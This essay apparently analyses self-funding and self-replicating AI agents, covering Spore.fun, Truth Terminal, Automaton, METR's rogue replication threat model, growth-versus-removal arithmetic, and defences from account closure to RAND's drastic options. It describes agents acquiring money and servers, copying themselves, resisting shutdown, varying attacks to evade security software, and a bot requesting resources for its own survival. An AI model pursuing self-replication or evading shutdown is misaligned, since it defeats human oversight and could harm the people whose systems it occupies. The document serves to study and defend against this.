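The bicycle seller might have a competitor who sells the same parts and also uses an AI agent. At first, both owners approve every refund and purchase themselves. Then the competitor lets her agent approve those under $50 by itself. Her customers get an answer within a minute instead of the next evening, and some of the bicycle seller's customers switch to her.

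Approving a small payment can also cost more than the payment itself. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests that an agent might pay a tenth of a cent for a single use of a model, and far less to look up a database record. If a person who earns $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to approve that model payment, the approval costs 25 cents, or 250 times as much as the service. Xu adds that people could not oversee millions of agents by hand. These are good reasons not to approve each payment, but people can still control spending, because an owner can set a monthly budget in a minute. However, the agent can keep spending that budget long after the owner has stopped monitoring it.

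Next, the competitor has her agent work without waiting for messages. OpenClaw agents do this with a "heartbeat", waking up at regular intervals to look for work and do it. Bankless' *Web 4 Cost of Autonomy* credits OpenClaw with making this a standard feature. The heartbeat lets the agent reorder brake pads before they run out, but it also keeps the agent running when nobody writes to it.

Before Christmas, she allows the agent to start extra copies of itself when orders pile up. Large websites have long used software that does this and usually shuts the copies down when traffic falls. An owner who pays for the servers will want that too, so automatic scaling doesn't by itself lead to endless growth. But the agent now has the tools and permission to copy itself. Finally, after an outage on a busy Saturday, she tells it to restart anything that fails, on another company's servers if necessary.

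The competitor's agent can now spend money, start work unprompted, add copies of itself and replace lost ones. If she also ties its budget to its sales, because busy months need more servers, it can keep running as long as the shop sells enough. She would then have an agent that maintains itself, though she never asked for one. Each change helped her business within weeks, whereas the loss of control will matter only if something goes wrong or she stops watching. The bicycle seller may dislike this, but if he doesn't make the same changes, he has to accept slower service or higher costs.

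This pressure is stronger in some businesses than in others. A hospital or a bank may keep requiring human approval because its customers or regulators insist on it. Owners will delegate most readily where mistakes do little harm, as with refunds for bicycle parts. The agents with the most freedom will therefore tend to be individually unimportant but numerous. Their individual unimportance offers little reassurance, because the threat depends on how many there are.

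### Agents that pay their own way

Qu and colleagues call the end point of this development a *self-sovereign agent*, meaning one that earns and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without a human sponsor. On their definition, such an agent works without people watching it in real time and controls its own resources. It can also move or copy itself, so that no single company can easily shut it down, and it changes its methods when conditions change. They describe four levels on the way there:

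| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, computing power and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Also hold and spend money, and cover its costs on average | The host closes the one server or account it depends on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replicating | Also rent new servers and pass its keys, memory and instructions to copies there | People remove copies faster than the agents replace them |
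| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own methods and code, test the changes and undo bad ones | Faster removal, as at level 3, but the agents adapt to it |

The agents in the bicycle shop don't fit neatly into this scheme. They cover their rent and have spread to a second hosting company, which puts them at level 3. But the money they spend is legally their owner's, so his bank could still stop both by freezing his account.

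An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even. Qu and colleagues write this condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and $C_{\text{op}}$ is its total operating cost over the same period, including inference and failed attempts. Because the condition concerns averages, an agent that meets it can still run out of money in a bad month if it has no savings.

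Qu and colleagues mention two figures that give a rough idea of how much money is involved. They come from different systems, so combining them is only an illustration. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. Separately, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run under certain conditions. An agent with that income and running cost would spend $168 a week and keep $32. If setting up a copy costs $320, including a little under two weeks of running costs, the agent could afford one every ten weeks. If all the copies did equally well, one agent would become 32 in fifty weeks.

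The surplus is much smaller than either revenue or running costs, so a modest change in either has a large effect on it. A server that costs $5 a day would turn the $32 surplus into a $3 loss, and a 16% fall in revenue would wipe it out. If running costs fell by half, the surplus would rise to $116 and the agent could pay for a copy in less than three weeks. It is also doubtful that all copies would do equally well. Thirty-two agents writing the same kind of blog post would compete for the same readers, and each would probably earn less than the first one did.

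### Pictures for sale on Ethereum

People have already tried to build software that supports itself with its own earnings. One of the simplest attempts used no learning agent. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a small program that ran on Ethereum, a *blockchain* (a shared record that many computers keep and that no single one can alter). Each copy of the program held its own money and sold pictures generated from a short list of inherited numbers. When a copy had earned enough, it could create another with slightly changed numbers, so the designs that sold best produced the most copies.

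The team tried this in 2022 and counted 225 copies. They used a test network, where the currency has no real value, so nobody had yet paid real money to keep the population going. The copies were also only partly independent, because each held its own data but used a main program that they all shared, and the team ran a website to help people buy the pictures.

A program on Ethereum can't act until an outside account calls it. Masumori and colleagues solved this by having each copy pay its caller slightly more than the call cost. Anyone who wanted the small profit had a reason to keep the population running, even if they didn't care about it. Later software that needs people's help may also be able to pay for it.

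### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous on the social network X in 2024, raised far more money with less independence. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, trained an open-weight Llama model on his conversations with Claude. According to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, its posts inspired cryptocurrency traders to create GOAT, a *meme coin* (a cryptocurrency based on a joke, with little use except trading). The coins the bot received became worth more than a million dollars. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) states that the bot issued GOAT itself, but Agnew's account comes with an interview with Ayrey and is probably more reliable on this point.

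The investor Marc Andreessen also gave the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot had asked him for "a CPU to call my own", money for further training, and a reserve in case it could no longer earn. The request sounds like a plan for survival, but a model trained on conversations about AI might well write it without having any lasting aim.

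Truth Terminal did not copy itself, and Ayrey did much of the work of keeping it going. He told Agnew that he picked among possible continuations of its text. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* says he approved its posts and decided whom it interacted with, and Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* says a person had to copy its replies and post them by hand. But Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again of the First AI Agent* says the bot could post anything except racist material, which Ayrey filtered out. Ayrey also managed its money. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold its holdings of another meme coin privately.

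On most of these accounts, Ayrey could have silenced the bot by doing nothing. He kept it going, partly because he found it funny. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". A charming agent may therefore not need to escape human control if someone wants to keep it running.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, Hu and Rong's main subject, came closer to a self-supporting population. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network that rents out computing power, launched it in December 2024 under the rule that only AI may create AI. Each agent issued its own meme coin, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to rent computing power. An agent could have offspring if its coin's valuation (price per coin times number of coins) reached $500,000, and had to destroy itself if that didn't happen within a set time, such as 14 days.

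The money came from people speculating on the coins. Each offspring received a new wallet and an altered copy of its parent's settings, such as how often to post. All the agents used the same language model, so reproduction did not involve copying weights. They ran in *trusted execution environments*, sealed parts of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

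Hu and Rong studied the project through four months of posts, blockchain records and interviews with two developers. They counted two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. Average offspring per agent therefore fell from three in the second generation to two thirds in the third and a quarter in the fourth. A population shrinks if that average stays below one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone, leaving only the original agent running.

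Part of the reason was that other people's automated traders, called snipers, bought up each new coin the moment it appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect the agents, and Hu and Rong call these changes crucial to the survival of later generations. They also had a switch that could end any agent. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent's coins voted on what its offspring would be like. People were therefore involved at every stage, although the experiment was supposed to run without them.

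After one lucky period, the survivor's wallet held about $114,000, enough to run an agent that costs $1 an hour for 13 years without further income. But this way of raising money would be hard to repeat on a large scale. Buyers were betting on a coin's price, and part of the attraction was presumably the novelty of an agent that supports itself, which would fade as such agents became common.

### Newer projects

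In February 2026, Sigil Wen announced Automaton, which he called the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". COAI Research's *Position* quotes Automaton's slogan, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) describes it as an open-source harness that gives an agent a wallet of *stablecoins*, cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The agent can use them to rent servers, buy web addresses and pay for its own inference, and it can edit its own code.

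TBPN Digest says the agent's goal is to cover its own costs, which is not evidence that an Automaton has done so or had offspring that did. Someone also has to put the first money into the wallet. The agent regularly checks a public website for software updates, so the people who maintain that software can influence every agent that installs the updates.

Other projects advertise or test only part of the idea. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* presents an AI cartoonist called Sovra that "earns for its survival", though human contributors help improve it. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent that had to pay a running cost from its own account at every step. It ran for 2.36 days and needed two restarts. The experiment did not test earning, and the operator of the agent's computer could halt it at any time. A survey from May 2026, *Toward Web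 4.0*, lists agents that fund themselves from blockchain revenue among the areas with the least existing work.

### Would owners give up control?

The failures so far are partly technical, and better models may fix them. A more basic objection is that a business has no reason to build an agent it can't control. The bicycle seller would end up competing with his own agent if he couldn't redirect it or collect its profits.

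Qu and colleagues reply that developers mostly lose money because platforms suspend their agents' accounts or change the rules. An agent that can switch to another platform protects its owner's income. This explains why owners would want agents that are independent of other companies, but not why they would want agents independent of the owners themselves. The Spore.fun developers built their agents to resist interference from outsiders but kept the ability to shut them down.

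The most likely commercial product is therefore a compromise. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing the money when an agent copies itself. Each copy can keep what it earns, all copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep its own wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agents from reproducing by taking out the money. With separate wallets and a levy, the developer has less power but still gets an income. In the example with a $32 weekly surplus, a levy of half would give the developer $16 a week from each agent and lengthen the time an agent needs to pay for a copy from ten weeks to twenty.

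Owners can also lose control of an agent without intending to. Spore.fun's second generation consisted of Adam and Eve, two agents with identical code. After about two weeks of separate experience on X, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its offspring, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to what each agent had stored in its memory. They also found that hostile users could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. An agent may therefore behave rather differently a month after release, even if its owner tested it carefully beforehand.

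Some people don't want to control the agents they build. Masumori and colleagues wrote that they wanted to create an agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans". Xu considers agents mere tools as long as they depend on people to handle their money, and wants to end that dependence. Qu and colleagues compare such projects to Bitcoin and the free-software project GNU, whose creators did not set out to make a profit. A few enthusiasts would release fewer agents than an industry could, but that matters less if the agents can copy themselves.

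### Can agents earn enough?

Most of the income in the real projects came from gifts and speculation. To support a large population, agents would probably have to sell useful work, and in 2025 they were bad at it. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test made up of freelance projects such as animation, game development and architectural design. The agent Manus successfully completed only 2.5% of them. This result predates all the current leading models, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

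An agent could make a profit even if it succeeded at only 2.5% of jobs. It would need 40 attempts on average for each success, so if clients pay only for work they accept, $200 jobs would be profitable as long as each attempt costs less than $5. The bigger problem is that 39 out of 40 clients would receive unusable work. They would complain, and the platform would probably ban the agent long before its income averaged out to a profit.

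Long jobs are difficult because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has a 37% chance of completing a job of 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of completing one of 500. At 99.9% per step, its chance of completing the longer job rises to about 61%. An agent's ability to earn money could therefore improve quite suddenly, because a small gain in reliability can turn jobs it almost always fails into jobs it usually completes.

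Tests of skill also don't measure profit. Qu and colleagues observe that an agent may finish a job but lose money because it used so much inference, and they found no thorough benchmark that measures revenue and costs together. To test whether agents can support themselves, researchers would have to give an agent a fixed sum, let it run without help for several months and check its accounts. They should count any free work that people do for the agent as a cost, which would have made Truth Terminal look much less successful.

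Qu and colleagues concede that self-sufficiency is currently hard, but argue that an agent doesn't have to earn money at everything or all the time. It could specialise in one kind of work that it does well. Unlike a person, who has to eat every day, it could also stop running inference when no work is profitable, and so pay almost nothing while it waits.

Self-supporting agents could spread even if the average agent doesn't break even. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical lineage in which one agent fails because it takes on jobs that are too hard, while another underbids its rivals and earns enough to pay for copies, which inherit its strategy. If one agent in a hundred finds a profitable niche, its copies can multiply while unprofitable agents run out of money. But the niche has to be large enough to support the copies, and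 the market for ten-cent blog posts may be too small.

### Can providers cut them off?

An agent that earns money still needs other companies to run its model and server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes between *intelligence autonomy*, the ability to decide what to do, and *execution autonomy*, the ability to keep running when somebody wants to stop it. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy. A cryptocurrency wallet gives an agent neither, and an operator can still switch off the model or its server. Agents can also use ordinary payment systems already, as the one in the bicycle shop does.

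Large language models run on ordinary computers that somebody owns, so an agent that uses one isn't necessarily as permanent as a program on a blockchain. Hu and Fangting point out that nobody can recall a program from a blockchain, and that stopping a single one in 2016 required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. But even Suzuki's agent, which had only 416 weights, depended on an ordinary computer.

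Qu and colleagues answer that companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't prevent them, because an agent can spread across several providers and countries. Some providers also ask customers few questions, and a company that sells computing power has no commercial reason to turn away a customer who pays on time. Hu and Long (2026) note in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that an agent can already buy inference on open-weight models with cryptocurrency, without opening an account.

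An agent may find it harder to replace the platforms where it earns money than the servers it runs on. Spore.fun's agents could rent computing power from anyone who sold it, but their buyers were on X. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from accounts that used its programming interface, and in April 2025 banned "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour. An agent that loses its account loses its audience, even if it can move to another server overnight. A freelance agent would likewise lose its good reviews if it lost its account on a job site. Providers may therefore find it easier to cut off agents' income than to shut them down. The fourth premise concerns whether they could remove a population of agents faster than it makes copies.

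### Agents that outlive their owners

The objection about control assumes that the agent has an owner who wants to control it. Hu and Fangting describe three ways this can stop being true. The owner may die, as in a fictional statement they wrote to illustrate the problem, in which a family member says, "My father is dead and his agent has not noticed." The owner may also lose the digital keys that control the agent, or be an organisation whose members gradually stop taking part. The agent does not have to do anything to become independent in any of these cases.

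A bank usually freezes a customer's account once it learns that the customer has died, so an agent that pays from that account will stop when its bills come due. A blockchain doesn't record whether a wallet's owner is alive, so an agent that holds the keys to its own cryptocurrency wallet keeps running if it earns enough. But without an owner, nobody notices if the agent's behaviour gradually changes, and it may be hard to say who is responsible for any harm it does.

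Hu and Fangting's work is speculative design and does not report a case of this happening to a working agent. Owners may leave agents running through apathy more often than because they have died. The bicycle seller is alive and could stop his agents in an afternoon if he remembered them. Many people forget about subscriptions that cost them money every month, so they may well forget about agents that cost them nothing.

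Some people would choose to leave behind an agent that acts for them after they die. Hu and Long built a website where an AI interviewer helps visitors draft instructions for such an agent. One participant wanted the agent to keep correcting their photographs on social media forever, because "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." Another wanted an agent to greet their grandchildren every year at Qingming, the Chinese festival for honouring ancestors, and suggested that the grandchildren could send it money to pay for its computing power. Others wanted an agent to keep giving to charity.

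The website only simulates these agents and has never activated one. The answers also came from people who chose to visit a site that invited them to imagine an afterlife agent, so we can't infer from them how many people would want one. But they show that people can want an agent to outlive them for reasons unrelated to profit, and several visitors wanted the agent to last forever.

Such an agent might not need to earn anything. In Hu and Long's design, the owner leaves it an endowment, and it spends only the investment income. An agent that costs $1 an hour to run needs $8,760 a year. At a 4% return, that would take an endowment of $219,000, which is less than the price of many houses. If computing gets cheaper, the same endowment could support several copies, provided the agent's instructions allow it to make them.

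## Whether a spreading population could be removed

The fourth premise is that the agents will make copies faster than people remove them. Owners, hosting companies and security teams shut down unwanted software every day, so they would certainly remove some copies. But a small difference between the speeds of copying and removal can decide whether the population grows or shrinks.

### Copying against removal

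Suppose that each running copy makes new copies at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day, and that people shut copies down at a *removal rate* of $\mu$, the share of running copies that they remove per day. A population of $N$ copies then gains $\lambda N$ copies a day and loses $\mu N$, so

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (\lambda - \mu)N \quad\text{and therefore}\quad N(t) = N_0\,e^{(\lambda-\mu)t},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of copies at the start. The population grows if $\lambda$ is greater than $\mu$ and shrinks if it is smaller.

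Zhou and Freeman expected replicators on cheap devices to take days to double, so assume a doubling time of three days before removals. This gives $\lambda = \ln 2 / 3$, or about 0.231 a day. Starting from 100 copies, the formula gives these results:

| Removal rate $\mu$ (per day) | Average life of a copy | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | About 105 million |
| 0.20 | 5 days | About 640 |
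| 0.25 | 4 days | About 32 |

The figure of 105 million copies is not a forecast. If each copy needed a GPU that rents for $1 an hour, renting them all would cost $2.5 billion a day. If each copy also carried weights as large as those in the Palisade tests, the last doubling alone would require transferring more than six million terabytes in three days. Agents on stolen machines pay no rent, but the supply of poorly protected machines with suitable hardware is limited. Air and colleagues add that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware, which would further limit where they could run.

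A simple way to include such limits is to assume that only $K$ suitable machines exist and that a copying attempt fails if the target already holds a copy. The copying rate then falls to $\lambda(1 - N/K)$, and the population levels off at $K(1 - \mu/\lambda)$. With 100,000 suitable machines and a removal rate of 0.20, it settles at about 13,000 copies. This assumes that a cleaned machine can be captured again. If its owner also repairs it to prevent that, both $K$ and the population fall.

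Real growth may slow well before machines run out. In the seven-day experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm's numbers rose roughly in a straight line at first, then more slowly as only the machines that were difficult to infect remained. The exponential formula, which predicts faster and faster growth, probably overstates how quickly a population could spread, even if nobody tries to stop it.

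Small changes in removal matter so much because growth depends on the difference between the copying and removal rates. With copying at 0.231 per day and removal at 0.20, the population grows by about 3% a day. Raising removal by a quarter, to 0.25, makes it shrink by about 2% a day. After a year, the growing population would have reached eight million (if it could find the machines), while the shrinking one would probably be extinct. The break-even point is an average life of 4.3 days per copy, so the population would grow if a security team took an average of five days to remove each copy and shrink if it took four.

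At a removal rate of 0.25, however, the population takes about eight months to fall from 100 copies to one. If people lose interest and stop removing copies on day 60, when 32 remain, the population returns to 100 within five days.

The formula also assumes that removals grow in proportion to the population, so that people remove ten times as many copies when there are ten times as many. A human team can't do that for long. Suppose a team can remove at most 25 copies a day. If it starts with 100 copies, it eliminates them all in about 11 days. If it starts with 120, the population makes almost 28 copies a day, which is more than the team can remove, and after 60 days there are 12 million copies if nothing else limits growth. The outcome then depends heavily on the starting number, which is a strong argument for acting early and for automating removal.

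Chance also matters while the population is small. If copying and removal happen at random at these constant rates, a lineage that starts from a single copy dies out with probability $\mu/\lambda$. At a removal rate of 0.20, 87% of single-copy escapes would therefore die out, even though the average population grows. Five independent escapes would still have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one lasting lineage.

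### METR's threat model and what has changed since

METR, which grew out of the team behind the 2023 tests, described the sequence in a research note, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024). It begins when a capable model gets out of its developer's control, because the developer releases the weights, somebody steals them, or agents inside the company set up their own deployment. The agents then raise money, obtain computing power and multiply. They spread across enough separate sites to survive shutdown attempts, and the population does large-scale harm.

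The note uses *business email compromise*, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment, to illustrate how much agents could earn. With 5% of that market, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If each agent cost $1 an hour to run, $200 million would keep about 23,000 running continuously for a year. That is far fewer than 105 million, but no criminal gang has 23,000 members who can work without rest. The 5% share is only an assumption, though. Human fraudsters can use AI too, and banks would presumably respond to a sudden rise in fraud.

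METR thought shutdown would be hard because the authorities would have to find many separate groups of machines rather than one data centre. After speaking to experts, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these groups. Overall, it found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

METR nevertheless gave this threat a lower priority than some others, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. A rogue population has to gather computing power bit by bit, while companies and governments can use whole data centres and AI systems at least as good as the ones they are trying to remove. The agents must also do many things well at once, and a model that could do so would probably already be dangerous in other ways, for instance if criminals used it. This case is weaker if the population could grow large before anyone looked for it.

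METR returned to the subject in late 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By then it treated rogue replication as one of two main routes to an AI takeover, along with AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It defined rogue replication as an agent's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to keep people from shutting those resources down.

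METR's assessment relied on the model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was about 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR projected an upper bound of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026 and thought that even 20 hours would be too little for rogue replication. It also noted that agents do worse in messy real situations than in tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and such mistakes would be more damaging to an agent trying to evade police and fraud investigators.

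That outlook covered only six months and has expired. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR had said only that a model with less than 20 hours probably couldn't replicate successfully, so the new figure removes that reassurance but doesn't show that these models could. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold higher, at tasks that take people weeks, and the models are still some way short of that.

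METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents used inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but not ones that would withstand a determined effort to shut them down. Agents that had spread beyond a company would be harder to remove, because nobody can search everyone's computers the way a company can search its own.

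Concern about such a population has spread beyond specialist groups. The Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers find it increasingly plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in November that rogue agents could take over the internet. These warnings show that informed people take the threat seriously, but they don't include values for $\lambda$ or $\mu$.

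*The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the strongest claim, arguing that shutting down servers and monitoring requests to AI companies become ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. This doesn't follow, because reliable replication raises the replication rate $\lambda$, but the population still shrinks if defenders can keep the removal rate $\mu$ higher.

### Finding the copies

Before people can remove a copy, they have to know that it exists and that nobody wants it. The worm built by Guan and colleagues was easy to notice because it connected back to its other copies in regular ways and reused passwords across machines, both of which security software can look for. But the researchers deliberately left out concealment, and they warn that a hostile version could include it.

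Agents that rent their servers are harder to identify because they don't break into anything. To the hosting company, the second agent in the bicycle shop looks like a customer who pays on time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem inside organisations, where copies that a company believes it has retired keep running as a "shadow population". The company may still be responsible for what these copies do, even if it doesn't know they are running.

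The cause of the damage may be unclear even when the damage is obvious. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises at the research organisation RAND, each designed for 10 to 16 players, in which people played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. Halfway through, after a week had passed in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Until then, they had favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, rogue AI or someone else. A week of confusion would allow a population that doubles every three days to grow fivefold.

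Many players thought that existing capabilities would be insufficient and that stopping the agents might be nearly impossible. The scenario assumed that the agents were already throughout the world's digital infrastructure, so the exercises are not evidence that agents could spread that far. They are better evidence about preparation; the players wanted a ready-made plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and noted that the government would depend on private network owners for information.

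### Patching and separating networks

A *patch* is a change to a program that closes a security hole. Patching mostly lowers the copying rate $\lambda$, because copies that spread by breaking in have fewer machines they can enter. Suppose patching halves the number of vulnerable machines, and this halves the copying rate from 0.231 to 0.116. With a removal rate of 0.20, 100 copies would then shrink to fewer than one after 60 days, instead of growing to 640. Partial patching can therefore be enough to eliminate the population, as long as people also remove copies.

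Patching takes time, because organisations have to check that a patch won't break the software they depend on. Agents that learn could make any delay more dangerous. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. But it spread slowly enough to give defenders some time. It took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. Faster chips and more efficient models would shorten that time.

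Separating networks limits how far a copy can spread from any one machine. In the experimental network, every machine could reach every other. A company can instead divide its network into small sections and require a fresh check of identity and permission for each request, even those from inside the network. An agent that takes over the reception computer would then have no direct route to the accounts department. These measures create extra work for administrators and some irritation for employees, whose legitimate requests will sometimes fail.

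Neither measure affects agents that rent their machines. The bicycle shop's agents could keep multiplying on perfectly patched servers in well-separated networks, because the hosting company sells them access.

### Closing accounts and freezing money

Hosting companies and AI developers can remove those agents by closing their accounts, which can be very quick once they know which accounts to close. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are combining several layers of defence because a powerful AI system runs on many machines and has "no single plug to pull". These layers detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI overhauled its response system after agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI now aims for fully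 automatic shutdown in severe cases.

Automation can remove more than the 25 copies a day that the team can manage, but it can also shut down many legitimate agents by mistake. Suppose that a company hosts a million agents and 1,000 of them belong to an unwanted population. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 unwanted agents and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If the company shuts them all down automatically, more than nine in ten of the agents it removes will belong to customers who have done nothing wrong. It could have a person check each case first, but that would slow removal down again.

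Cutting off an agent's money both slows its copying and speeds up the removal of existing copies. An agent that can't pay can't rent a machine for its next copy, and the hosting company will shut down its existing copies when the rent is overdue, without anyone having to identify them as dangerous. Qu and colleagues suggest freezing or seizing an agent's funds, watching for unusual patterns of automated server purchases, and adding costs or checks for a human where buying is fully automatic. Each of these measures also inconveniences ordinary businesses, which automate their purchases for good reasons.

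A bank can freeze an account, but Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the blockchain's own rules. Stopping an agent's payments therefore depends on the companies that accept them. Agents on stolen machines avoid these measures because they don't pay for computing. Payment controls and patching therefore complement each other, and a population that can both rent and steal machines will be harder to stop than one that can only rent or only steal.

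The person who deploys an agent can limit the number of copies, computing resources and total spending in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such caps but places rogue replication at the edge of what a deploying organisation can control. Once copies have spread across many owners' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down. A cap would have been enough for the bicycle seller, who could have limited his agent to one server and a budget that ran out unless he renewed it. Caps are less useful against an agent that can change its own harness or find other money.

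### The drastic options

If all this failed, a government might consider measures that affect whole countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and by itself. He assumes an extreme emergency in which an AI system has spread, or will probably spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He leaves out local steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he thinks these would usually be better if people knew where the agents were.

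One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the resulting *electromagnetic pulse* damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings would protect much of the equipment inside. Metal siding without windows, for example, cuts the strength of the field to a tenth, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulses could also badly damage the electricity grid and harm everyone who depends on it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. This remedy seems sensible only against a population of agents that is already close to killing everyone.

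A second possibility is to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or the physical connections. Its design makes this difficult. There are more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Interfering with the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since organisations based in the United States run most of its central servers. But many computers keep their own copies of the directory, and a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly.

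An internet shutdown would slow copying but would not remove existing copies. It might also slow removal, because the people hunting the agents use the internet to share information and reach distant machines. Meanwhile, it would disrupt hospitals, banks, water companies and traffic systems. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could at best contain the AI, and people would still have to eradicate it by other means.

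The remaining option is to release other software against the agents. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power the agents need, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find the agents and delete them. In the model, vermin would reduce the number of suitable machines, while hunters would raise the removal rate. Hunters would have an advantage because they could use whole data centres, while the agents would have to use whatever machines they could find. But a hunter that spreads by itself and fights a clever opponent needs much of the independence that made the original agents dangerous. People might have to control it so tightly that it became too weak, or risk having a second population to remove.

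Vermeer considers such tools the most promising of the three options, though still highly speculative, and finds none of them likely to be reliable. He favours planning with other countries beforehand and preventing the situation altogether. His conclusions apply to the extreme case he assumed, in which the AI can survive without human maintenance and work around a damaged internet. Removing a population that depends on rented servers and income from blog posts would be far easier and would not require explosions.

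### Why haven't ordinary worms taken over?

Self-copying programs have circulated since the 1980s, and none has taken over the internet. Anyone who expects learning agents to do better has to explain what would be different.

Worms have spread quickly and done great damage. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Both used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues note that patching has been enough to interrupt such outbreaks, because an ordinary worm cannot switch to another way in. Its copies also tend to look and behave alike, so a security company that learns to recognise one can recognise many others. Patching lowers the copying rate and recognition raises the removal rate, so the outbreak dies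 down.

A learning agent can weaken both patching and security software as defences. When a patch closes one hole, the agent can look for another, and when security software recognises one pattern of behaviour, the agent can try a different one. The worm built by Guan and colleagues already varied its attacks from machine to machine. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reports on that work, but adds that not all experts see a reason to panic.

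Selection can also make a population harder to remove. Suppose that 90 of 100 copies are easy for security teams to recognise and have a removal rate of 0.40, while the other ten are harder to recognise and have a rate of 0.15. The average removal rate is 0.375, which is above the copying rate of 0.231, and the population falls to about 40 within two weeks. But the ten harder copies multiply faster than they are removed, so by day 60 the population has grown to about 1,300, almost all descended from those ten.

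But defenders also learn. If the teams in this example worked out on day 30 how to recognise the remaining copies, and removed them at a rate of 0.40 from then on, fewer than one would be left on day 60. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use the same kind of AI to find and repair their own weak points before a worm does. Defenders can do this openly, on good hardware, with access to the source code and the owner's passwords, while an intruder lacks most of these advantages.

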